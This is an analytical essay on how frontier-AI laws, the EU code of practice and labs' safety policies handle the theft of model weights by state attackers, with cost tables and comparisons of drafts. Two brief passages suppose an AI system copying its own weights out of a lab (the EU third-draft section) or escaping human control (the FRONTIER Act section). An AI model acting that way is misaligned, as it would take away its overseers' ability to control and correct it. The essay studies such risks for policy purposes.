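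It isn't clear that SB 1047 would have stopped anyone from publishing weights. Its security clause prohibited unauthorised access, and a company that publishes its model authorises everyone. The bill also counted an unmodified copy as a "derivative", and the security duty covered only derivatives under the developer's control, which excluded downloaded copies. But developers also had to prevent unsafe modifications, which nobody can do once the weights are public, and liability for later misuse was a further deterrent. Open-weight developers had good reason to be nervous about the bill, but more because strangers might modify or misuse their models than because spies might steal them.

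Secrecy can be worth having even if it eventually fails. If a state steals an American model *T* months from now, and would otherwise have built or downloaded an equally good one *E* months from now, the theft puts it ahead by *E* − *T* months, or by nothing if *T* is longer than *E*. Publishing the model makes *T* zero. The figures below are illustrative.

| When the state would have an equal model anyway | Advantage if the developer publishes | Advantage if theft takes 1 month | Advantage if theft takes 10 months |
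|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 12 months | 11 months | 2 months |
| After 3 months | 3 months | 2 months | None |

When the state is a year behind, defences that hold for ten months are very valuable even though they eventually fail, because they cut the time it gains by theft from 11 months to 2. When it is only three months behind, the same defences reduce that gain by just two months. The size of the gap therefore matters at least as much as the skill of the spies, on which Zuckerberg and Andreessen rested their case. If the gap is short, the irrelevance objection is a better argument for publication than the claim that theft is inevitable. If Andreessen was right about nightly downloads, *T* was close to zero and the labs' existing secrecy was barely delaying theft, but better security might still have delayed it.

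The number of people who obtain a model also matters. Publishing the weights gives them to everyone permanently, whereas a state that steals them has to steal again to get the next version. This matters less to someone worried mainly about the Chinese military, because publishing a model that China has already stolen adds little to that threat. But SB 1047 was about mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure, which small groups might also attempt. For those harms, a model held by one intelligence service is much less dangerous than one on the open internet.

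Zuckerberg could reply that publishing a model has benefits that theft doesn't, because universities and small companies get the model too. That is a serious argument for open models, but it doesn't depend on whether foreign spies target American labs. A head of security who agreed with Andreessen about the nightly downloads could equally ask for the budget to reach SL4.

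## Which attackers later laws and codes name

Since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has adopted a code of practice for companies that train the most capable models. All four final texts cover the security of model weights, but none singles out state attackers. SB 1047 would have made developers take account of advanced persistent threats, and one draft of the European code would have required SL4 from any developer that could reasonably foresee an attack by a state.

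This outcome would suit a developer that wanted to save money on security. But developers didn't necessarily cause it, because the drafters had their own reasons for describing the attackers vaguely.

| Text | Attackers named in the security clause | Where state attackers stand | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors" | Inside the duty | None |
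| EU code, first draft, November 2024 | Insiders only | Not mentioned | None |
| EU code, second draft, winter 2024–25 | "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors, including insider threats" | Outside the duty; more protection "encouraged" | SL3 |
| EU code, third draft, March 2025 | "non-state-level adversaries", including human and AI insiders | Inside the duty if the developer reasonably foresees them | At least SL3; SL4 against states |
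| EU code, final, July 2025 | "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors" | Inside the duty if the developer expects them | None |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | "sophisticated actors" | Inside the duty by implication | None |
| SB 53, California, September 2025 | "internal or external parties" | Covered, but not singled out | None |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois, July 2026 | "internal or external parties" | Covered, but not singled out | None |
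| FRONTIER Act, US House, July 2026 (in committee) | None | Covered, but not singled out | None; a federal official could set one |

### Four versions of the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". It doesn't define "adequate" or name the attackers. The code of practice fills in these kinds of details. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators assume that a company following it complies with the matching parts of the Act, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

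Independent experts wrote the code. The EU's AI Office selected them partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome, and they held workshops with AI developers as well as open consultations. The European Commission published their first draft in November 2024. It would have required developers to protect unreleased weights in proportion to the model's risks, and it suggested measures such as screening for insider threats. The draft didn't mention any outside attacker, and the experts asked readers which security standards should apply.

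The experts drafting the code received 354 submissions on the first draft. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) then adopted RAND's scale and required SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. It only "encouraged" SL4 or above for developers who expected "state-level adversaries" to try to steal their weights. The experts said they expected feedback on the choice of SL3.

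After another 336 submissions, the experts made the requirement stricter and added attackers to the list. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would still have required developers to have at least SL3 protection against everyone else, but also to research and implement SL4 protection if they "reasonably foresee security threats from RAND OC4-level adversaries". It also counted AI systems as possible insider threats, in case a model tried to copy its own weights out of the lab.

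The experts did make other concessions in the third draft. In a note on the changes, they explained that after feedback about "the prescriptiveness of security measures", they now set a goal and let developers choose how to reach it. They also let developers prioritize the riskiest models. They don't mention the new SL4 duty in the note.

The European Commission's final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) dropped both that duty and the SL3 minimum in July. Each developer instead writes its own "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and must take the model's capabilities into account. The code cites RAND's study only as an example of guidance that a developer might compare itself with.

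State attackers may still count as "other expected threat actors". Developers have to keep the risk from model theft "acceptable", with a safety margin, and give the AI Office an unredacted account of their Security Goal and how they meet it. An official could ask why a company left out foreign intelligence services, especially if the company had publicly warned about them. Under the third draft the official could have pointed to SL4, but under the final code the official and the company would have to argue about what is adequate.

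### The price of foreseeing a spy

The third draft would have given developers an unusually direct reason for threat denial. If a developer with 500 employees had admitted that it foresaw an OC4 operation, it would have had to spend an extra $75 million a year on security staff, based on RAND's staffing figures and the earlier assumption of $1 million per person. That estimate excludes any lost research time. A start-up with 50 employees would have paid about as much, because RAND's SL3 team has at least 24 people however small the company is. A lab with 5,000 employees would have needed no extra security staff, so its main burdens would have been new equipment and slower research.

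The word "reasonably" made it somewhat harder for a lab to claim that it hadn't foreseen an OC4 operation. These operations are routine for the top cyber nations, so a regulator could have argued that any frontier lab should foresee one. The third draft would then have effectively required SL4 from every leading lab. If the regulator read the word more leniently, a lab could have avoided the duty by keeping its threat assessments optimistic.

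The final code has a weaker version of the same problem. A company that expects state attackers has to include them in its Security Goal and implement measures appropriate to that goal. If it doesn't expect them, it can plan only for criminals and insiders. Removing the fixed level made both choices cheaper, because companies have more room to negotiate over what is "appropriate" than over SL4, but planning only for criminals and insiders still costs less.

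Lawmakers could avoid this incentive by basing the duty on something other than the developer's own prediction. For example, they could require SL4 for any model above a certain capability level, or let a government agency with access to intelligence decide which labs are likely targets. The developer could still argue that SL4 was too expensive or impossible, but it would no longer save money by underestimating the threat from state attackers.

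### When open models catch up

The final code also exempts developers from the security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. None of the earlier security drafts had this exemption. The exemption turns the irrelevance objection into a rule, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download.

The exemption makes sense for theft, but it is hard to apply because it doesn't specify how to compare two models with different strengths. A model could be worse than an open-weight rival at most tasks but better at finding software flaws, which might be what an intelligence service wants. A developer has a clear interest in choosing a comparison in which its own model does worse, though outsiders can at least check by testing the open model.

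The exemption makes less sense for sabotage. If a state plants a backdoor in a model that banks and hospitals use, the damage doesn't depend on whether a better model is available for free. Because the exemption covers the whole security commitment, the code would no longer require the developer to keep that intruder out, though other laws or the developer's customers might.

Open-weight developers had an even simpler concession from the start. Every version of the code ends the duty to keep weights secret once the developer publishes them. The American laws cover only "unreleased" weights, and the FRONTIER Act covers only "nonpublic" ones. None of these texts therefore contains the permanent secrecy rule that would have made open-weight releases illegal, though open-weight developers may still dislike them.

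### Who asked for the changes, and who signed

The experts' notes are the best evidence of what commenters wanted, but they rarely identify who wanted it. The third draft says that "many stakeholders, in particular providers" thought the second draft required too much paperwork, but on security it mentions only "feedback". Developers had an obvious reason to complain about detailed security rules, but so did independent security specialists, who often worry that a fixed checklist will become outdated.

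According to the notes, the experts accepted commenters' complaints that the measures were too prescriptive or should be more proportionate to the risk. These are at most versions of the disproportion objection. In the notes on security, the experts don't report anyone arguing that foreign states have no interest in model weights.

Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, responded to the code's third draft in *EU AI Act* (2025), which gives a sense of what smaller developers cared about. In the opening summary, Hugging Face criticises two of the code's categories of systemic risk and the weaker transparency requirements, which it considers bad for smaller organisations. The summary doesn't mention SL4, even though the third draft had just introduced it as a duty.

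Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the final code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

xAI accepted the chapter containing the final security wording and rejected the others, which would be surprising if that wording had been a serious burden. Meta's refusal is also hard to blame on security costs, because it could have ended the duty for any model by publishing the weights, as it had been doing with its leading models. But these decisions were about the final wording, and we can't infer from them whether the same companies would have signed the third draft. Knowing that would reveal the most about what they thought of SL4.

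### California moves to disclosure

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, tried again in California in 2025 with SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he rewrote the bill after a state report on frontier AI strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. The rewritten bill requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it.

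Security is one of ten items the framework has to cover. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must explain how the developer protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". External parties include state attackers, but also amateurs guessing passwords. The item doesn't specify how capable an intruder the defences should stop, so a developer could comply by describing sensible defences against amateurs.

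Under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer's protections inadequate, but SB 53 mostly holds developers to what they have written themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the whole law for this. The advocacy group preferred New York's original RAISE Act because it required reasonable cybersecurity protections and would have given the public recourse against companies that failed to provide them.

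A law like SB 53 can also discourage a developer from mentioning state attackers. Suppose two labs have identical defences. One publishes a framework promising to withstand routine state operations, and the other promises only to follow industry best practice. If an intelligence service breaches both through a routine operation, the first lab has probably broken its promise, while the second may not have. The first lab's lawyers would therefore have had good reason to remove the reference to states, even if everyone at the company expected states to attack.

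Customers and investors create the opposite incentive, because they may prefer a lab that promises more. Illinois has a similar law, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, about 1% of the yearly cost of the SL4 team in the earlier estimate. A fine of that size is unlikely to make a lab redesign its security, but the lab might still delete a sentence to avoid the fine, since that costs nothing.

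SB 53 is also weaker than SB 1047 on reporting theft. SB 1047 required a report of any theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophe, but SB 53 requires one only when unauthorised access to the weights results in death or bodily injury. A lab would not have to report a theft by an intelligence service that quietly used the model to speed up its own research. California therefore won't learn about the most likely kind of state theft through these reports, even if the lab detects it.

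### New York and Illinois follow

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It required a safety protocol with reasonable protections against unauthorised access and misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". That phrase doesn't mention governments either, but it would have been hard to read as meaning only amateurs.

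Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains that the amended New York act and SB 53 now share a core template, which Illinois copied. The earlier reference to sophisticated actors disappeared during a rewrite of the whole law, so its removal does not show a decision about spies.

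Copying is even easier to see in Illinois. The text on the Illinois General Assembly's website requires the framework to cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from the same "internal or external parties" as in California. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, used almost identical words. Once one state had a clause that companies could accept, other legislators had little reason to write a new one and reopen the argument.

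Lisa Nee, a lawyer at a health company, writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that the Illinois law requires safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. This is a fair summary of the clause's purpose, but the clause lets the developer decide how strong the safeguards should be, so a reader of the summary might expect more protection than the law guarantees.

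Illinois did add an audit requirement that could matter for security. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that, starting in 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. An auditor could find that a company that promised SL3 in its framework has only reached SL2, but would have much less to test if the company had promised "industry-standard protections". A company that names a more capable attacker therefore also faces a more demanding audit.

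Revenue thresholds like this one select developers by their ability to pay for compliance, but are much worse at identifying which weights a state would want. A young lab could spend billions on a leading model before selling anything, and an intelligence service would have no reason to wait until the lab had more revenue before trying to steal it. The California Legislature acknowledged part of this problem in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), where it warned that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

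### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill in July 2026, with four co-sponsors from both parties. The bill grew out of a broader package, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

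The security item in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the shortest of all. It requires a large developer's framework to cover "Cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". This is mostly California's wording, but it omits "by internal or external parties", so the bill no longer refers to any attacker. The omission probably has no legal effect, since a transfer is unauthorised whoever makes it.

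The rest of the bill is stronger than the state laws and could lead to requirements that cover state attackers again. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, covering every item in the list, including weight security. The Under Secretary could set protection against state attackers' routine operations as the minimum. Developers would then have to comply with the federal rule as well as their own promises.

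Congress would in effect leave the question to an agency. That might help, because officials can update a regulation as attackers improve and can consult intelligence services more easily than a legislature can. It would also move the debate to a technical consultation that few voters will follow and where labs have most of the information about costs. The national security practitioners who worried about the government's dependence on industry claims would have reason to worry about this too.

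The penalties would be large enough to affect spending. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. After 100 days, the penalty for a single violation could reach $100 million, as much as the SL4 team costs in a year. A developer might therefore fight hard over the minimum requirements, and its main incentive to play down state attackers could come during the rulemaking.

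The bill also makes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. This may be more useful for finding out how often states steal models than a clause naming states as attackers. Labs can only report the thefts they detect, but a government record of attempted and successful intrusions would still be much better evidence than the few public cases.

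Some of the definitions leave gaps. A "large" developer must have over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the previous three years. A lab with $3 billion in spending and $40 million in revenue would be exempt from the framework requirement, and so from the security item. Spending on security counts towards the $1 billion. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and $750 million in other AI spending would therefore qualify as large if it also spent $100 million a year on a security team for three years, though few companies are likely to be in that position.

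"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly too. It covers deaths, serious injuries or property losses above set limits, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control. A rival government that steals a model and gains two years of AI research doesn't cause such an incident. Because frameworks exist to manage catastrophic risks, a developer could argue that it only needs to protect the weights from people who might use them for mass harm. States could use them that way too, but the loss of national advantage that worries many officials would not count.

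The largest developers would face an extra test, in which government-licensed assessors would check whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, defined as one at which the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its risks. An assessor who applied this definition literally could pass a lab that spent nothing on security, even if the spending would be well worth it. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $100 billion, and society expects to lose $2 billion from catastrophes after a theft. A $250 million security programme that prevented the whole loss would save society eight times its cost, but the lab could pass without it because the benefits already exceed the risk.

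The earlier inequality, (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*, would be a better test because it leaves out the model's overall benefits. Under the bill's definition, those benefits can justify poor security if they are large enough. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could correct this.

### What industry wanted from Congress

The public argument over the 2026 federal proposals has mostly been about state laws. An earlier package, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), circulated as a discussion draft in June and would have banned states from regulating AI model development for three years. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, many in the industry wanted a ban like this to avoid a patchwork of rules, while some activists on the left and right wanted states to go further. Chip Roy, a conservative congressman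 from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

Preemption can save a company money whatever the company thinks about state attackers, because complying with one law is cheaper than complying with three, even if all three contain the same security clause. The saving on security would be small, because California and Illinois already use the same words. That suggests the industry's interest in preemption had more to do with other rules, such as California's requirement to disclose summaries of training data, which the June draft would have overridden.

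The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban would stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's summary doesn't list the physical or digital protection of weights as a separate category, so a state might argue that it could still require SL4. A developer would reply that weight security is part of the federal framework. If courts agreed with the developer, preemption would block a state law that named advanced persistent threats, as SB 1047 did, even if the federal rules didn't name them.

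Start-ups have little reason to oppose the federal security clause, since very few have spent $1 billion on AI. If they oppose the bill anyway, security costs are probably not the reason.

### Earlier federal attempts

Some federal proposals came closer to addressing the threat from foreign states. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report how they protected training "against sophisticated threats" and how they protected model weights. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information through regular reports. The department would have learned which attackers each lab was preparing for, but it would not have required any lab to prepare for more. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

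The department had by then also issued its AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of the weights of the most capable closed models. It didn't control open weights. Export controls are inherently about foreign countries, so the rule didn't need to mention state attackers. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, citing the burden on companies and damage to relations with other countries. Most of the controversy was over limits on chip sales, so the end of the rule is poor evidence of what AI developers thought about protecting weights.

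Congress also had a more direct option in S. 5616, a Senate bill with a section on "Cybersecurity standards for covered frontier artificial intelligence model developers". Senators introduced it in December 2024, at the end of a Congress, and it expired within weeks. Nearly every bill introduced that late fails, so security costs aren't needed to explain its failure.

### Why state attackers dropped out

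In the United States, the preference for disclosure explains most of the change. SB 53 replaced almost every substantive duty, not just the security clause, with a requirement to describe and follow a plan. According to Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, the law lets companies design their own practices because they have much of the technical expertise, while disclosures and government checks provide evidence for later policy.

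The bill's sponsors also make it less likely that lobbying by AI developers alone explains the bill's terms. California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. These are advocacy groups, not AI developers, and they had nothing to gain from cheaper security. They presumably thought a modest law was better than another veto.

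Lobbying may still have been an indirect cause. Companies spent much of 2024 fighting SB 1047, and they helped make an enforceable duty of care look politically impossible. Legislators who write a bill with that fight in mind will ask for less, even if no company lobbies them about advanced persistent threats. The companies' letters in 2024 were about liability and misuse, so if lobbying removed state attackers from Californian law, it was probably as a side effect.

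Feasibility is a better explanation in Europe. The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, less than five months after the third draft. The experts acknowledged in that draft that some security measures could take up to a year to implement. A lab that accepted the SL4 duty in March and started immediately might still have been in breach in August.

The final code lets developers introduce security measures in stages as their models become more capable. The experts could therefore have addressed this problem by making SL4 a later stage, with a date or a capability threshold, instead of dropping it. They also dropped SL3, which is much easier to reach. This looks more like a general retreat from fixed levels than a concession on state attackers, and it fits the earlier complaints about prescriptiveness.

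A dislike of fixed levels doesn't fully explain the final text, which explicitly requires developers to consider criminals and insiders and leaves only the remaining attackers to the developers' own expectations. Someone who merely disliked fixed levels could have added "state-level adversaries" to the list without losing flexibility. A developer trying to save money would have wanted states left off, but European institutions might have wanted that too, because EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The second draft had also already put states outside the basic duty before anyone had commented on a specific level.

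The drafts therefore show the order of events but little about motive. Protection against state attackers was first optional, then a conditional duty, and finally a matter for each developer to judge. The strictest version came after two rounds of comments, which fits poorly with the view that industry feedback steadily weakened the code. The change from a duty to developer judgment came after the third round, and the final text has no note explaining it.

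The submissions from that round would be the most useful evidence. If the Commission published them, researchers could count how many developers asked it to remove the SL4 duty and sort their reasons into the five objections. If a developer wrote that no lab could reach SL4 by August, its letter would support the feasibility explanation. If a developer wrote that intelligence services were not a realistic threat while it was warning governments about Chinese espionage, its letter would be the clearest example yet of a developer playing down state attackers.

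## What the labs' policies and public warnings say about state attackers

No law or code adopted so far sets a security level, so a lab's own frontier safety policy is the best public guide to which thieves it plans to stop. Such a policy explains how a company will keep the risks from its models acceptable. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy.

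These policies are voluntary, and companies often rewrite them. If security costs influence a lab, the effect should be easier to see in its policy than in its speeches, because keeping a promise to stop state attackers costs far more than warning about them. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) with policies that OpenAI, Meta and xAI published in 2025.

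| Lab | Attackers the commitment covers | State attackers | RAND level | Reason or limit given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers; insiders without access to the weights | Outside its current standard | None for itself; SL4 recommended to the industry for some future models | Not yet achieved; rivals would have to act too |
| Google DeepMind | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | Covered only when models can replace its AI researchers | SL2+, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model | Costs to innovation; works only if the whole field joins |
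| OpenAI | Not specified | Not specified | None | May adjust if a rival releases a risky model |
| Meta | Not specified | Not specified | None | At the highest risk level, only what is feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI | Motivated non-state attackers | Outside | None | None |

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic calls the protections on its most capable models AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which is a different standard from RAND's similarly named SL3. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic aimed to make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and very expensive for states. It rewrote the policy in October 2024, and by April 2025 the test was only whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers".

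The standard still covered all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees under a foreign government's control. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and to sophisticated insiders who work for nobody else. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days after the change, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

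Anthropic says in the policy's changelog that its models did not yet warrant protection against either group. Its main worry at that level was that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to make chemical or biological weapons. It thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also said that few employees could steal the weights, so employees added little to the risk.

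This argument is a version of the irrelevance objection, because it concerns the damage from a theft and not the chance of one. It is weak because the number of possible thieves matters less than what a thief does with the weights. If a single employee posts them online, everyone gets a model without safeguards, and Anthropic can't undo the leak the way it can fix a jailbreak. The argument is stronger when the employee spies for a state, since an intelligence service would probably keep its copy secret.

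The timing looks suspicious because a company about to declare that it meets a standard has a reason to remove the parts it can't meet. But it also has an innocent reason to reread the standard closely, and would tend to find any mistakes in the scope then.

Anthropic's explanation had changed by February 2026. In its first Risk Report, it excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders with persistent access to the systems that process weights. It wrote that stopping nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025 it had called protection against such insiders unnecessary. Both statements can be true, because its models had become much more capable in between, but Anthropic did not identify the point at which the protection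 became necessary.

A footnote in the same Risk Report extends "sophisticated insiders" to anyone who can request temporary access to those systems. That could include many researchers, and perhaps staff at Anthropic's cloud providers. RAND's SL3 should probably stop insiders, so ASL-3 falls short of SL3 on this point.

Anthropic doesn't claim that its security controls would stop an intelligence service, but they would still slow one. The report lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, approval by a second employee for access to weights, and a new login every hour for privileged accounts.

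### A promise becomes a recommendation

The exclusions matter most for future models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's old policy promised a pause if its models were about to reach the next capability level and the company couldn't put the required protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced that promise with two lists, one of what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

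Anthropic's current policy recommends that the industry defend against state attackers, but it doesn't promise that Anthropic itself will keep them out. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. For the weapons models, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. For the research models, it plans experimental security projects, complete records of critical development work and outside review.

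Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused to build protections while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the announcement, Anthropic also cited RAND's view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible". But RAND made that judgement in 2024 about SL5, while Anthropic recommends SL4. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that SL5, unlike the levels below it, will require industry and government to work together. Anthropic's case for not promising SL4 therefore rests mostly on competition.

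The company did keep some firm promises, but they depend on what its rivals do:

- If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their protections or delay.
- If a single rival adopts a much better measure, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided that this would cost no more than it cost the rival.

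Anthropic says that in a close race against careless rivals, the situation that worries it most, it would strongly consider a delay, but it does not promise one.

The SL4 recommendation also has a diplomatic exception, under which labs would need to defend only against attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. If Chinese developers and their government joined such a regime, the recommended level could fall, even if Chinese intelligence still wanted American models for military or commercial reasons. The exception makes sense in a policy about preventing catastrophes, but it wouldn't satisfy an official who worries about losing a national advantage.

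### Google DeepMind weighs security against innovation

Google DeepMind is unusually open about the cost of security. Its framework recommends a security level for each "critical capability level", a point at which a model could contribute to severe harm without added protections.

For models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress. It recommends SL4, the first level meant to stop states, only for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost as employing that team.

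The reasoning differs by type of danger. For weapons, Google DeepMind argues that the groups who would gain most from a model lack the resources to pose a serious threat of stealing it. Like Anthropic's footnote, this assumes that the thief and the user are the same. A capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell them to a terrorist who lacked the skill to steal them.

For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states might want the model. It still thinks that higher security, "and the resulting costs to innovation", is probably not warranted, because defenders could automate their work and society could adapt after a theft. Google DeepMind is arguing that the damage would be too small to justify the expense, but it gives no figure for either, so an outsider can't check the comparison. The conclusion also depends on defenders being able to fix their systems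 before the thief attacks them.

Google DeepMind stops at SL3 for models that accelerate research because it expects the acceleration to come from models combined with a company's own tools and workflows, which would make the weights less valuable by themselves. This reason is easier to test, because Google DeepMind could give the same model to an outside research team without those tools and measure how much faster the team works. If the team gained nearly as much as Google's own researchers, the case for a higher level would be stronger.

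Google DeepMind accepts that SL4 may substantially hinder innovation but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. It considers all of its security recommendations "of limited social utility" unless others follow them too. Its framework also allows lower security if it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. If every lab used that rule, they could all stay at SL2, each citing the others as justification.

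A footnote adds that Google DeepMind follows RAND's goals for each level, not its detailed measures. The company could therefore claim SL4 without the yearly cap on output or the 100-person security team that RAND lists, provided it found another way to stop the same attackers.

Nevo criticised an earlier version of the framework for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2+ addresses part of that criticism by covering insiders and organised criminals, whom SL2 would miss. It may also include practice attacks that imitate APT groups, although Google DeepMind doesn't design the level to stop those groups. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the change but notes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

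### Is there any point in going first?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both argue that one lab's security achieves much less if its rivals don't follow. Whether they are right depends on how similar the labs' models are. Suppose three labs have equally good models and a state needs only one of them. Suppose also that the thefts are independent, and that each lab has a 60% chance of having its weights stolen, which strong security would cut to 20%.

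| Labs with strong security | Chance that the state gets at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| One | 87% |
| Two | 74% |
| All three | 49% |

The first lab to improve its security lowers the state's chance of success by about 6 percentage points, while the last lowers it by about 26. The first lab pays as much as the last for about a quarter of the benefit, so its reluctance is understandable even if it cares only about the public.

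If one lab is well ahead and the state wants that lead, however, the same improvement cuts the state's chance of success from 60% to 20%, whatever the other labs do. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is alone in the lead fits this reasoning. Google DeepMind may relax its recommendations for a model no better than public ones, but it makes no firm promise about a model that is far ahead. Sabotage is another exception, because a backdoor in one lab's model harms that lab's customers however secure its rivals are.

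If only its rivals hold a lab back, it should support common rules, and Anthropic partly does. It writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, possibly through national regulation. Google DeepMind wants the whole field to adopt the recommendations in its framework, but the framework doesn't propose anyone to enforce them.

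### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Nevo complained that even for models that make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely, OpenAI commits to no "concrete security measures, benchmarks, or processes". That is slightly too harsh, because an appendix describes general controls such as restricted access and independent audits. But the framework doesn't specify a RAND security level or name the attackers the controls should stop, so outsiders can't judge how strong the controls need to be.

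OpenAI has described the threat more specifically than its own commitments. In May 2024 it wrote that sophisticated attackers with strategic aims were pursuing AI technology, and it called for chips that would keep weights encrypted until they were in use. The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. All three leading closed labs have therefore made at least some of their safeguards depend on what their competitors do.

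xAI undertook in 2025 to stop theft by a "motivated non-state actor", which leaves out states without giving a reason. Meta promised to protect models at its highest risk level as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". No other policy in the table limits a security promise by its commercial cost so directly. A company with that clause never has to deny that spies are coming, because it can accept the threat in full and still decline to pay for the defence.

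### What the labs tell the public

The closed labs rarely treat foreign theft as a remote danger in their public warnings. When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, Anthropic proposed channels for sharing threat intelligence between labs and government agencies, faster security clearances, and new security standards for AI data centres. OpenAI's submission focused more on competition with China and described the Chinese lab DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled.

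Anthropic's most detailed accusations have been about distillation. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*, the company accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. None of this involved stolen weights.

A lab can fight distillation by closing accounts and asking the government to act against foreign competitors. These measures cost far less than SL4 and protect the lab's sales, so it might publicise distillation eagerly even if it hoped to avoid any duty to stop an intelligence service. Warnings about distillation are therefore weak evidence of how seriously a lab takes the theft of weights.

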